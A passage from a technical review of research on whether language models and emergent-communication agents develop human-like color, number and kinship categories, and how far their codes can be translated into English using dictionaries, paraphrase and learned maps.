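The two lines of work also measure distance from human language differently. Carlsson and colleagues used gNID, which ignores labels. If agents swapped the words "green" and "purple" but kept English's category boundaries, their gNID from English would be 0, but their drift would be large. An observer could easily translate this vocabulary with a dictionary built from the agents' actual usage, but would mistranslate it by assuming that "green" still meant green. The observer would also have less reason to check the meaning of a familiar word than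 that of an invented symbol such as word 417.

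## Whether language models form human-like color categories

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, provide a different test from agents that learn in a naming game. They learn by predicting the next piece of text in huge collections of human writing. Their training does not reward them for trading complexity against accuracy, as the information bottleneck (IB) objective does, so if their color categories are efficient, the circularity objection to Tucker and colleagues' agents doesn't apply. But the models may have copied their categories from people, since the text they learn from includes a great deal about color.

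In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) tried to distinguish copying from the models' own bias. They first asked models to name colors in English, then had some of the models pass on invented color words. They revised the paper in March 2026, but its newest models date from early 2025.

### Naming colors in English

Earlier, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) gave models colors as hex codes, the six-character codes used on web pages. According to Imel and Zaslavsky, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the small Mistral 7B Instruct recovered the color naming systems of English and Russian when given colors this way.

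Imel and Zaslavsky tested 39 models from six families: Gemini, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Olmo 2 and GPT-2. Each model named the 330 chips of the World Color Survey (WCS) one at a time, with no record of its earlier answers. It had to choose from the eleven basic English color terms plus *peach*, *lavender* and *maroon*. The prompt gave the amounts of red, green and blue in each color as numbers between 0 and 1 in sRGB, the standard color system for screens. A deep red chip, for example, was (0.736, 0.131, 0.202). Models that accept images also named colored squares.

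The models varied widely, and many had less complex color-naming systems than English speakers do, although they were trained on vast amounts of English. Larger models generally came closer to the English system, and so did models with *instruction tuning*, extra training on following requests. Gemini 2.0 and the tuned Gemma 3 27B came close, but no model matched the English system exactly. The tuned Llama 3.3 70B did not do especially well, despite its size.

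Two other models, Olmo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, produced systems that resembled WCS languages with very little written text more than they resembled English. Imel and Zaslavsky were surprised by this and suggest that such models may have human-like categories even when those categories don't match the English ones. That is possible, but the WCS includes 110 languages, so a fairly simple system is likely to resemble one of them.

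The training history of Olmo 2 32B hints at where the English categories come from. Its match with English rose only slightly during training on up to 6 trillion *tokens*, or pieces of text, then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage of training. The data for that stage included high-quality and academic text as well as examples of instructions, so the jump can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

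The format of the colors also mattered. Images seemed to help smaller models, but they did not help the larger ones and sometimes made them worse. When Imel and Zaslavsky gave four of the best models CIELAB coordinates, all four did worse and their categories became noisier. In CIELAB the deep red chip is roughly (41, 60, 30). CIELAB reflects perceived differences better than sRGB does, but people rarely use it to describe colors online. The models' success therefore seems to depend on having learned a common notation from text.

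### Passing on invented words

Good English naming could be simple imitation. To look for something deeper, Imel and Zaslavsky reproduced Xu and colleagues' chains of human learners with language models in place of people. They relied on *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. A chain works like this:

1. The prompt lists colors with invented words such as "Tovo" and "Feglu". There are six examples for each word allowed, so a chain with six words starts from 36 examples. The prompt never mentions color and calls the sRGB numbers "features".
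2. The model labels all 330 chips, one per prompt. Each prompt repeats the examples and the model's last ten answers.
3. The program draws a new set of examples at random from these labels and puts them in the next generation's prompts.
4. The chain runs for up to 13 generations, the length of the human chains. It stops early if every chip gets the same word twice in a row.

The first examples pair colors with words at random. In one starting set, two almost identical dark shades are called "Narp" and "Blim". Each chain allowed 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 14 words. In the chains with up to six words, Imel and Zaslavsky used the same starting examples as Xu and colleagues. They added the 14-word chains for comparison with English.

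This design removes two possible sources of resemblance to human categories that were present in earlier experiments. The models receive sRGB numbers, so CIELAB does not shape their input. The program also draws every chip equally often, whereas Carlsson and colleagues' agents learned from a need distribution estimated from human color naming.

The main chains used Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, all instruction-tuned. On average, their systems became more efficient, more like the optimal IB systems and more like WCS languages. They came close to the frontier after about four generations, much as the human chains did. But only Gemini's final systems covered the human range of complexity.

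| | Gemini 2.0 | Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B | Four smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of final systems | Similar to the range of WCS languages and human chains | Lower part of the WCS range | One word in 19 of 20 chains, two words in the other |
| Effect of rotating the final systems | Clearly less efficient and less like WCS languages | Less conclusive | – |
| 14-word chains compared with a simple nearest-neighbor program | More efficient and more human-like | Less human-like | – |

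The rotation test greatly strengthens the case for Gemini because it shows that the position of the categories matters as well as their tidiness. Gemini's systems also scored higher than the human chains' systems on both efficiency and similarity to WCS languages. But people make slips when they label 330 colors, and random slips would lower both scores, so the higher scores don't mean that Gemini is more human-like than people.

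The nearest-neighbor program gives each chip the word of the closest example in sRGB. Gemini's better results show that it did more than copy the nearest label. However, a single odd example can easily make the program choose the wrong word, because it uses only one neighbor. A program that compared several neighbors, or that measured distance in CIELAB, would be a harder test.

### Could the model recognize the colors?

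Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that models which name English colors well have a human-like bias toward IB efficiency and are not merely mimicking their training data. The invented words rule out the simplest kind of copying, because no one has written about which colors are "Tovo", but the model could still be recognizing the numbers as colors and grouping them using what it has learned from human writing.

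The models could plausibly recognize the numbers as colors. In the English study, Gemini and Gemma named the same kind of numbers correctly when the prompt asked for a color but didn't say that the numbers were sRGB values. But Imel and Zaslavsky found that describing the numbers as RGB could improve performance, so recognition isn't automatic, and a prompt that mentions only "features" makes it harder.

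Their experiment with *Shepard circles* strengthens the suspicion. These circles, which Carr and colleagues used with people, vary in size and line angle. Gemini had trouble when each circle was described by two numbers, so Imel and Zaslavsky showed it images. They suggest that Gemini couldn't connect the numbers with anything perceptual because probably no text online does so, whereas text about color is common. If they are right, the color result depended on text about color. Gemini's human-like color categories would then reflect a bias it acquired from people, even though nobody taught it the invented words.

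When given images, Gemini produced categories that became more compact over the generations and depended on both size and angle. Imel and Zaslavsky treat this as early evidence that the bias extends beyond color. The experiment was small, with four words and four chains shown, and Imel and Zaslavsky did not test whether the systems became more efficient. By contrast, none of Carr and colleagues' human chains ended up using both dimensions. But people had to remember the words, while Gemini had the examples in its prompt, so the comparison isn't a fair test of their biases.

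Researchers could test directly whether a model recognizes the colors by swapping the red and blue numbers in every prompt. The swap would leave all the distances between colors in sRGB the same, so a model that only compares numbers should do about as well as before. A model that recognizes colors would treat a yellow chip as cyan, and its categories would fit the real chips worse.

Even if Gemini recognizes the colors, comparing it with people is still useful, because Xu and colleagues' participants could also see the colors and all spoke English. Knowing that a chip is red also doesn't determine how to divide 330 chips among three words, so Gemini must have applied its knowledge flexibly. If Gemini also sorted the chips using only a few English words, as Xu and colleagues had people do, the results would show how far its invented systems differ from English with fewer words.

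The method can't show where a bias comes from. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, developed it to elicit a model's existing assumptions, including its knowledge of the world. A long chain reflects the learner's prior, as Griffiths and Kalish proved for ideal learners, and a language model's prior includes whatever it learned from text. Imel and Zaslavsky say the precise origin of the bias is unclear and list training data, instruction tuning and model size as possible sources.

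### Why most models lose categories

Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended up with simple systems because they are worse at learning from long prompts. The evidence for this is good in the 14-word chains, which require a model to use 84 examples at once. Before each round of labeling, the researchers checked whether the model could repeat the words for the examples in its prompt. Only Gemini ever reached 80% accuracy in the 14-word chains, and only occasionally.

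In the chains with up to six words, all four models reached about 80% or more, so a failure to read the examples is a weaker explanation there. Small lessons probably contribute, because a random set of 36 examples will leave out a word that covers 16 of the 330 chips about 15% of the time. In the 300-example lessons that Carlsson and colleagues used, a word that common would almost never disappear by chance. But Gemini kept more distinctions despite the same risk, so the models must also differ in how they extend a word from a few examples.

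Knowledge of English colors doesn't explain the difference either. Gemma 3 27B came close to the English system in the naming study, but its chains still became simple. Human text may therefore supply the information about color, while in-context learning determines how much of it a model can use to maintain an invented system. The experiment can't test this properly because all four models were instruction-tuned and Imel and Zaslavsky chose them for doing well at English naming (although they also cite Llama 3.3 70B as a large model that fell short). Running chains with untuned versions of the same models would help separate the explanations.

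A bias toward simplicity could also produce much of the pattern. In many chains from all four models, complexity first rose as the systems approached the frontier, then slowly fell as they moved along it. Carr and colleagues simulated learners that preferred simple systems, and informativeness rose and fell in much the same way. A chain can also stay close to the frontier while losing almost all the information a listener needs. Gemini's rotation results are harder to explain this way, but 13 generations may be too few to show whether its more complex systems would last.

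The results also depend on the prompt. When Imel and Zaslavsky left out the record of the model's last ten answers, chains collapsed into useless systems more often. Increasing the record to 20 or 50 answers made no significant difference. They included the record as a rough substitute for human short-term memory, which is reasonable, but the results therefore describe a model with this aid and not the model alone.

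*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) also supports the idea that language models compress more than people do. It uses classic psychological data on categories, rather than color chips, to compare human categories with *embeddings*, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. In the paper's later version, which covers more than 40 models, the embeddings broadly agreed with human category boundaries but lost finer distinctions. People's categories were less efficient by the paper's measure because they preserved more nuance. This resembles the simple color systems of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, but embeddings and naming are different kinds of evidence, and a model may be able to express distinctions that its word embeddings don't show.

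Compression could also come from training in general. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* (Conklin et al., 2026) found that models whose internal compression is closer to optimal tend to perform better on a wide range of benchmarks. It also found that models compress differently, probably because their data and training methods differ. If training in general produces an efficiency bias, models would not have to copy it from human color words. But the study doesn't examine color naming, so the connection is speculative.

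### Tests with images

Newer color tests mostly measure how well models use existing words. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested five models that process both images and text on 957 color samples. The models named typical colors well but did much worse on less typical ones. Some used mainly basic terms, while others added words for lightness. Across nine languages, the models did much better in English and Chinese, which the paper attributes to unbalanced training data. Changing a model's language component changed its color naming independently of its visual processing. This supports the view that text shapes color categories even in models that process images.

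*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compared people with 162 models that had learned to match images with captions, using a board of colors and 100 words. The selection of training data strongly affected the results. Many models' answers were further from the human consensus than a typical person's, and the models' uncertainty about a word's color differed systematically from the variation among people. Models can therefore agree with people on the most common names but differ at the fuzzy boundaries of categories, which matter for IB efficiency.

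Neither study passes invented words through a chain, so neither shows whether newer models share Gemini 2.0's bias. Language models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the simple systems of Gemma, Llama and Qwen don't establish a limit on what language models can do.

### Adding communication

Imel and Zaslavsky's models learn from one another's labels but never use them to communicate. This may be another reason many of their chains became simple, as Carlsson and colleagues' learning-only chains did. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) draws on the same idea from research with people, in which languages degenerated when learners passed them on without using them to communicate. Imel and Zaslavsky propose adding communication to their chains in future work.

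Researchers have combined artificial languages and referential games in experiments with language models, but not to study color naming. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), people and models first learned 15 random word–meaning pairs, then used the words with a partner. The study compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs. Afterwards, the human participants labeled 27 meanings, 12 of which they had never seen. According to *GlossoGen* (2026), related work from 2025 found that language models develop structured languages over rounds of such games, that the structure helps them generalize, and that transmission favors languages that are easy to learn.

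A color version would give each model a partner that has to pick out or reconstruct the chip. If Gemma, Llama and Qwen then kept more categories, a lack of communicative pressure would explain their simple systems. If they still lost categories, limited in-context learning would be the better explanation. Neither result would show that the categories are independent of human language. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) states the same limitation for symbolic notations that language models use for reasoning. These notations are kept if they help a model solve problems with less text, and some come to resemble notation that people can read. The paper does not claim that they are invented independently of human language, because both the models and the problems come from people.

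## Evidence from kinship, numbers and other domains

Color suits naming games unusually well. CIELAB has only three dimensions, and a small step in any direction leads to a slightly different color, so words easily spread from one shade to its neighbors. Most words have no comparable space in which researchers could measure, for example, whether an aunt is closer to a grandmother or to a sister. If the color results depend on a smooth space with few dimensions, they may not extend to most other words.

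Researchers have also trained agents to name numbers, which lie on a line, and relatives, who differ in features such as sex and generation. The number results largely agree with the color results. Agents that name relatives also come close to the theoretical optimum, but that experiment's efficiency measure doesn't distinguish sensible categories from senseless ones.

### Words for numbers

Some languages have only a few number words. In an *exact restricted* system, such as "one, two, three, more than three", each word covers a definite set of numbers. In an *approximate* system, the words are vague, like "a few" and "many". Carlsson, Dubhashi and Johansson (2021), in *Learning Approximate and Exact Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, found that networks can develop both kinds of system.

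The speaker receives a number from 1 to 20 and sends one of ten words, and the listener guesses the number. Both agents earn the same reward, which depends on d, the difference between the guess and the number. The researchers tried three formulas:

| Reward | Guess off by 1 | Guess off by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − d/20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 1/(1 + d) | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| exp(−d) | 0.37 | 0.007 |

Each network learns to predict the reward for every possible choice, then makes the choice with the highest prediction. In every round, the program switches off a random part of the network, which changes the predictions slightly and leads the agent to try alternatives. Each agent learns only from its own choices and the shared reward, unlike the agents in Tucker and colleagues' main runs, which received corrections from the other agent's network.

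The researchers trained 6,000 pairs of agents with each formula, using a need distribution based on how often each number appears in English texts, where small numbers are by far the most common. They classed a system as exact if the speaker used one word for each number more than 90% of the time, and as approximate otherwise. They measured a system's complexity by its number of words and how poorly it communicated by the listener's average surprise, as Kågebäck and colleagues did for color.

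Both kinds of system came close to the lowest cost a search program could find for the same number of words. When small numbers were more common, their cost was also close to that of the 21 human systems compared, 15 exact and 6 approximate. Carlsson and colleagues then kept the first reward formula and changed only the need distribution. The agents stayed close to the optimum but generally used more words when all numbers were equally frequent.

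The evidence for resemblance is weaker. For each vocabulary size, the researchers combined the codes of many pairs into one consensus system, grouping numbers that often shared a word. They compared a few of these systems with human ones on a chart but did not score the similarity. The consensus systems looked similar to the human ones but were slightly less precise for small numbers, especially with the first formula, which hardly penalizes near misses. A consensus can look more human-like than the individual codes behind it.

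A rough match to human systems is also much easier to reach for numbers than for color. If each word covers an unbroken run of numbers, there are only 171 ways to divide 1 to 20 among three words. Small numbers come up often, which favors divisions that give them words with narrow meanings, as human systems do.

In the approximate systems, as in people's approximate number words, the spread of a word's meaning grows in proportion to the size of the numbers it covers. The *Weber fraction* measures how fast it grows. The best-fitting values for the agents were 0.31 with the first two formulas and 0.44 with the third, similar to the value reported for adult speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language. An error of one has the same effect on the agents' reward whether the number is 2 or 15, so the pattern probably comes from the need distribution. In people, it may come from how they perceive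 quantities.

### Words for relatives

Kinship lacks both the order that numbers have and the partial credit that agents earned for close guesses in the number task. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, gave agents a family tree with 32 relatives in five generations around a central person, Alice or Bob. The input includes each family member's sex and relative age. It links only parents and children, so the agents have to infer other relationships, such as being someone's sister. The agents are *graph neural networks*, which build a representation of each person partly from the people linked to them.

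The speaker sends one of 128 words for a relative, and the listener picks that relative from six candidates. All relatives appear equally often in training. The researchers chose the input features to reflect distinctions that human kinship terms make, so the input may favor human-like categories, much as CIELAB may for color.

Le and colleagues estimated need by counting phrases such as "my mother" in large collections of English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese text. If a word could refer to several relatives, as "brother" can mean an older or a younger one, they divided its count equally among them. They used these frequencies only to score the codes, so differences in need between the four cultures could not influence what the agents learned.

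The scoring differs from the color model in one crucial way. Speakers know exactly which relative they mean, so the researchers dropped the speaker's uncertain meaning, M. Complexity is the information that the word carries about the relative, I(U;W). Information loss, L, is the listener's average surprise on learning who the speaker meant. It satisfies

L ≥ H(U) − I(U;W)

where H(U) is the listener's uncertainty before hearing the word. The two sides are equal if the listener interprets words ideally, knowing how often each relative comes up and how the speaker uses each word.

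Under this definition, every naming system is optimal if the listener is ideal. Suppose people talk equally often about a mother, a father, a sister and a brother. One code has a word for parents and a word for siblings, while another has a word for the mother and brother and a word for the father and sister. Both codes have a complexity of 1 bit and a loss of 1 bit, and both lie on the frontier. The definition doesn't include any similarity between relatives, so the strange grouping loses no more information than the familiar one. On the ring of four hues, by contrast, grouping opposite hues conveyed nothing, because the listener's reconstruction was the same for both words.

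A code's distance from the frontier therefore depends entirely on how well the listener knows the speaker's usage, not on which relatives share a word. This makes the comparison with people hard to interpret. Nobody had recorded how human listeners understand the words, so Le and colleagues simulated listeners. With ideal listeners, all four languages lay exactly on the frontier, as the formula guarantees. With listeners that changed their answers at random 1% of the time, the languages lay further from the frontier than the agents' codes did, but a lower assumed error rate would have brought the languages closer to it.

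The agents' level of complexity is not an independent finding either. Their training rewarded success and put no limit on complexity, so the researchers limited it by *early stopping*, which meant using the networks from the point in training when their accuracy was closest to that of human communication. They regard this as a stand-in for people's limited lifespans. The analogy may be reasonable, but the length of a person's life isn't set by how accurately they communicate. Like the complexity penalty in Tucker and colleagues' color experiment, early stopping brings the codes close to human languages but doesn't explain why human languages have the complexity they do.

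The agents' development is more informative. Early in training, they used few words and the listener lost a lot of information. They gradually used more words, which made their codes more complex and brought them closer to the frontier. Unlike Tucker and colleagues' color codes, these codes developed by gaining distinctions, as human color vocabularies are thought to do.

The structure of the game may explain why the kinship agents needed early stopping while Chaabouni and colleagues' color agents kept their codes simple without it. In the color game, very similar colors never appeared together, so they could share a word without confusing the listener. In the kinship game, any two relatives can appear together, so every distinction helps the listener. If the target shares a word with another relative, that relative is among the five distractors about 16% of the time, and the listener can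 then only guess between the two.

Le and colleagues do not compare the agents' categories with human ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents have anything like "aunt" or "grandmother". They could make this comparison with gNID, which doesn't need a perceptual space. They could also measure complexity by the length of the rules needed to define the words, as Kemp and Regier did for human kinship terms in 2012. A word covering both mother and brother needs a longer definition than a word for parents, so strange groupings would be less efficient.

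Vietnamese has different words for a mother's younger and older sisters, but it scored as less informative than the three European languages. The text counts suggest that this distinction adds little information because speakers rarely mention aunts. They often mention their children, but the Vietnamese word *con* means a child of either sex. It appeared about 10,600 times, compared with about 4,900 for the phrases that specify a son or a daughter.

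### Efficiency in human languages outside color

Studies of other human vocabularies support the efficiency theory, but none includes agents that invent words, so they are not evidence that networks converge on human categories. Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, studied Dutch and French names for 192 household containers. Containers have no standard perceptual space, so the researchers estimated similarity from how people sorted them into piles. Both languages were more efficient, and closer to the optimal systems, than all 10,000 shuffled versions of themselves, although two closely related languages are a small sample. Mollica, Bacon and colleagues (2021), in *The forms and meanings of grammatical markers support efficient communication*, found near-optimal systems for marking tense, number and the source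 of the speaker's information, with exceptions such as the tenses of Hixkaryana, a Brazilian language. According to Osmelak, Xu and colleagues, in *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication*, pronouns and verb forms also balance simplicity against accuracy. Chen, Futrell and Mahowald (2023), in *An information-theoretic approach to the typology of spatial demonstratives*, compared words such as "here" and "there" in more than 200 languages with all 21,146 possible systems in their model. The real systems were close to optimal, but only under suitable assumptions about how often speakers need each meaning and how serious it is to confuse two meanings. Some efficient systems were also unlike real languages, so the researchers added a preference for making the same distinctions at every distance.

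### What single-word codes leave out

The kinship speaker always sends its most likely word when the researchers score it, so its code has no synonyms. People use both "mother" and "mom", and the choice can convey formality or affection. Neither the game nor the efficiency score gives an agent any reason to make such a choice.

Agents that send one symbol also can't combine words or parts of words. In English, "grand-" adds a generation to "mother" and "father", and in Spanish, the endings *-o* and *-a* distinguish *hermano* (brother) from *hermana* (sister). An agent must learn each of these words separately. An English speaker can also say "my mother's older sister" when "aunt" is too vague, which a score based on single words doesn't capture. Pirahã, an Amazonian language, doesn't mark nouns for number, so Mollica and colleagues place its number marking exactly on the frontier, with zero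 complexity. They point out that such languages typically convey the same information through other constructions or context.

Grammar lets English numerals express any whole number exactly, so the relevant trade-off is between having few basic words and having short numerals, rather than between complexity and accuracy. Silvi, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Efficient Recursive Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a grammar that builds the numbers from 1 to 50 out of digits and multipliers by addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, 23 is 2 × 10 + 3 when the digits are 1 to 9 and the multiplier is 10.

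In each of 100 steps, the program proposed a small change, such as adding a digit or removing a multiplier. The agents tried the system with and without the change and kept the version that earned more reward. Starting from inefficient systems, they moved toward the frontier between vocabulary size and average expression length. Their final systems varied more in vocabulary size than human systems, and their lexicons did not exactly match human ones. The agents did not invent the grammar, and a program always supplied the shortest expression for each number. The experiment therefore shows only that reward can improve the vocabulary of an existing grammar.

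A numeral system could score perfectly on vocabulary size and length without being human-like. Silvi, Prasertsom and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the relationship between regularity and learnability in recursive numeral systems*, compare Mandarin with a made-up system that scores the same on both over the range from 18 to 25. Mandarin uses tens throughout, so 23 is two tens and three. The made-up system alternates between tens and nines, so 22 is two tens and two, but 23 is two nines and five.

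The researchers trained single networks to identify the number each numeral meant, using numerals from human and artificial systems. About 75% of the training examples were for 1 or 2. When the test had the same frequencies, regular systems were no easier to learn than irregular ones. When every number from 1 to 99 counted equally, regular systems were clearly easier, probably because a network could reuse what it had learned about parts of numerals. Regularity therefore helps when learners have to understand expressions they have rarely or never met. A game with a few dozen frequent targets and a separate word for each puts little pressure on agents to develop a regular system.

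Words like "every" and "most" express relationships between groups, as in "most swans are white", rather than naming things. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik discuss a proposed universal about such words, which implies that no language has a simple, one-part word meaning "an even number of". Agents that only have to identify one color, number or relative have no use for such words, so we can't tell from their codes whether networks would follow the same rule.

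## What overlapping categories let a translator recover

To understand an agent's word, a reader needs a human word or description that conveys the same thing. A resemblance score doesn't provide one, even when agents and people name the same things. How much a translator can recover depends on how the agents' categories overlap with human ones, and on whether the translator has more than a list of word pairs.

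### What a dictionary preserves

Let W be the agent's word for an item and V the word a person would use for the same item. Before seeing the agent's word, a translator's uncertainty about the person's word is H(V). Afterwards it is

H(V|W) = H(V) − I(V;W)

where I(V;W) is the information that the two words share. If H(V|W) is 0, each agent word corresponds to a single human word, and a dictionary with one entry per agent word is always right. If H(W|V) is also 0, the dictionary works in reverse too, and the two systems draw the same boundaries. At 1 bit, the translator is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely words. The best dictionary then lists the likeliest human word for each agent word and is sometimes wrong.

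People don't fully agree with each other either. In one of the ManyNames photographs, most people called the animal a bird, but some called it a duck. A fair test of a dictionary therefore asks how much more uncertain the translator is than a second speaker of the same language would be. If V′ is that second speaker's word, the extra uncertainty is

H(V|W) − H(V|V′) = I(V;V′) − I(V;W)

This connects the dictionary to gNID. If two speakers of the human language share 2 bits when they name the same item, and two speakers of the agents' code also share 2 bits, the extra uncertainty is 2 bits times the gNID. Tucker and colleagues' best color agents had an average gNID of 0.15, which would leave 0.3 bits of extra uncertainty. Agents trained only to succeed had a gNID of 0.42, which would leave 0.84 bits.

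The remaining uncertainty, unlike gNID, depends on the direction of translation, as the table shows for the ring of four hues. "Correct" means the translator picks the word a speaker of the target language would have used for the same hue.

| Translating from | Into | H(V\|W) | H(W\|V) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red / yellow / green and blue | Four separate words | 0.5 | 0 | 75% |
| Four separate words | Red / yellow / green and blue | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
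| Red and yellow / green and blue | Yellow and green / blue and red | 1 | 1 | 50% |

A dictionary can lose information without ever picking the wrong word, as in the middle row, where the listener no longer learns whether the hue was green or blue.

The last row contains the two equally efficient splits. Their words share no information, so either way of pairing them is right half the time, no better than chance. A listener who trusts the dictionary does worse than one who hears nothing. The average mismatch between the speaker's meaning and the listener's reconstruction is 0.31 bits when both use the same split, 0.5 with no message, and 0.71 with the dictionary, because half the time the dictionary makes the listener more confident of the wrong hues.

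### When a phrase works better than a word

Translation doesn't require matching categories, however. An English speaker can translate a word that covers both green and blue as "green or blue", which conveys exactly what the original did, although a dictionary with one English word per entry would be wrong about half the time.

A phrase of this kind is exact when every target word falls wholly inside one source category, so that H(W|V) is 0. A dictionary is always correct in the opposite case, when every source word falls wholly inside one target category and H(V|W) is 0. Paraphrase therefore works well for translating into fine-grained languages, while a dictionary makes it easy to translate into coarse ones but loses detail.

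Often neither condition holds. Berinmo's word for parts of green, yellow and orange cuts across the English categories, so no list of basic English terms joined by "or" matches it. An English speaker can still describe it with modifiers such as "yellowish", or by pointing to colors it covers. Joining words also fails between the two splits of the ring. The target language has one word for yellow and green and another for blue and red, so "one or the other" covers every hue. Even "on the border between them" is ambiguous, because the categories meet in two places, so the translator has to show an example.

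These methods work between human languages because speakers of both perceive the same colors and can tell which ones are alike. The translator uses this shared color space to learn what a foreign word covers, and the listener uses it to interpret the description. A dictionary needs only word pairs, with at least one example for every word, while a paraphrase needs examples of how each word is used across the space, a target language that can combine words, and a listener who understands the combinations.

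A paraphrase needs fewer examples when the word's category is convex. If the word covers two shades, the translator can infer that it also covers the shades between them. If the category is scattered, as "green" was after Zhang and colleagues' agents played their game, the translator would have to find and list each patch separately.

Some agents' signals also preserve the layout of the color space. In *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022) compared the distance between pairs of signals with the CIELAB distance between the colors they stood for. The two distances were very closely correlated for VQ-VIB agents (r² = 0.97) and less so for agents with one-hot messages (r² = 0.76). A translator who knew a few VQ-VIB signals could estimate the meaning of another from its position. But the experimenters had supplied this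 shared space, and a translator might not have one in common with an agent whose sensors were very different.

Translating into an agent's code is also hard because agents that exchange single symbols can't interpret a phrase like "green or blue". Signals in a continuous space can partly substitute for such phrases. In a location-finding experiment in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) gave a trained agent the midpoint between two signals it had learned. The agent often went to the midpoint between the two places they stood for. It had never received such a message in training, but it responded much as a person might to "halfway between the two".

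Neither a dictionary nor a paraphrase can add detail that the original message left out. In the steering-wheel example, an English speaker could translate the word for "veering" perfectly and still not know whether the car was veering left or right.

### Human languages as a yardstick

We can judge whether a distance of 0.15 is small by comparing it with the distances between human languages, which people manage to translate between. The published scores are not directly suited to this comparison because they use the closest match in a large set of codes or languages, whereas a translator usually has one particular code and one particular reader.

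A fair comparison would give human languages the same advantage by measuring the distance from each language to its closest neighbor among the others. The average distance over all pairs would be more useful to a translator who can't choose the partner language.

Two earlier experiments used human languages as the standard, with other measures of similarity. Xu and colleagues' chains of human learners met that standard, but Kågebäck and colleagues' agents did not. Agents trained for informativeness as well as success have better gNID scores, but those scores don't establish that these agents would meet the standard.

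A translator would need to know what kind of translation is possible, and even a good yardstick based on gNID would not show this. On the ring, the three-word language, which has one word for green and blue, is at a distance of 0.25 from the four-word language. A dictionary from the first into the second is right 75% of the time, and translating the shared word as "green or blue" removes every error. Two codes that each divide a continuous hue circle in half, with boundaries offset by 7.5 degrees, are also at a distance of 0.25. A dictionary between them is right about 96% of the time, but no combination of the two words corrects its errors.

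Human translators also have grammar, shared experience and the chance to ask what someone meant. An agent code could therefore be harder to translate than another human language, even if both are equally close to English.

The distances are larger for object names. The code from Gualdoni and colleagues that best matched English still had an NID of 0.55, which means that the two vocabularies shared less than half of the information in the more varied one.

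### Connecting agents' signals to English

The most direct evidence on translation from VQ-VIB agents comes from the ManyNames experiment in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*. Tucker and colleagues trained the agents on photographs covering only a fifth of the 442 most common names. A pretrained vision network turned each image into 512 numbers, and another network added noise. The speaker saw the target, and the listener chose between two images whose most common names always differed. The agents could therefore succeed with one word per name, but they needed finer distinctions to be fully informative.

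The researchers gave usefulness a weight of 1 and complexity a weight of 0.01, and trained five pairs of agents at each of several weights on informativeness. They then connected the agents' signals to GloVe, a published set of vectors for English words in which words with similar meanings tend to be close together. The test had four steps:

1. For a set of images, the researchers paired the speaker's signal with the GloVe vector of a name that someone had given the image.
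2. From these pairs, they fitted a linear map between the two spaces. Such a map can stretch, rotate and combine dimensions, but it can't bend the space.
3. A simulated English speaker named a new target by drawing one of the names that people had given it, and the map turned the name into a signal.
4. The agents' listener, which had never been trained on English, used this signal to choose an image.

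The map applies to the whole space, so unlike a dictionary, it can translate words that were not among the pairs used to learn it. It can also need fewer pairs. If the starting space has 100 dimensions, 100 independent pairs are enough to determine a linear map, however many words there are, and further pairs help to average out noise. A dictionary with 1,000 entries needs at least 1,000 pairs. The main article doesn't give the number of pairs the researchers used, so it's unclear from the article how few would be enough in practice.

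The listener chose correctly more often as the agents' codes became more informative, but performance levelled off once the codes were about as informative as the English names. Tucker and colleagues explain that the English speaker had become the bottleneck. If a person says only "dog", a listener that distinguishes 20 kinds of dog can't use the extra distinctions. In *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, a short report on an earlier version of this work, Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022) describe the same pattern in terms of complexity. More complex codes worked better with simulated English speakers, but only up to the complexity of English.

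The researchers also compared the two spaces without fitting a map. They took 100 random images, measured the distance between the agents' signals for every pair, and did the same for the GloVe vectors. They then checked whether pairs far apart in one space were also far apart in the other. The correlation was about 0 for the least informative codes. For VQ-VIB agents, it rose as the codes became more informative, peaked where they were as informative as English names, and then fell. The correlation was higher for VQ-VIB agents than for the other types of agent.

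Tucker and colleagues warned in 2022 that codes trained only to be informative may be too complex to align with people, and the fall seems to support this. But some of the fall may come from the measure itself. Two photographs that both get the name "dog" are at distance 0 in GloVe, while a detailed code gives them different signals. Each extra distinction can therefore lower the correlation, even if English speakers could describe it in a phrase. The test with the listener is closer to actual translation, and in that test the extra detail brought no benefit but did little harm.

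The experiment also cannot separate the effect of informativeness from that of complexity, because only the weight on informativeness varied and codes generally become more complex as they become more informative. The best match occurs near the level of English, but training agents with different complexity penalties would show more clearly whether limiting complexity improves the match.

On unfamiliar kinds of object, by contrast, performance generally kept improving as messages became more informative, although it levelled off for some types of agent. When the researchers let VQ-VIB agents combine four codebook vectors in one message, the listener picked the right image out of 32 about 60% of the time, more than three times as often as one-hot agents in similar tests. According to the 2025 paper, however, these combined messages were less human-like. The best code for new objects may therefore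 be more detailed than the one that best matches single English words.

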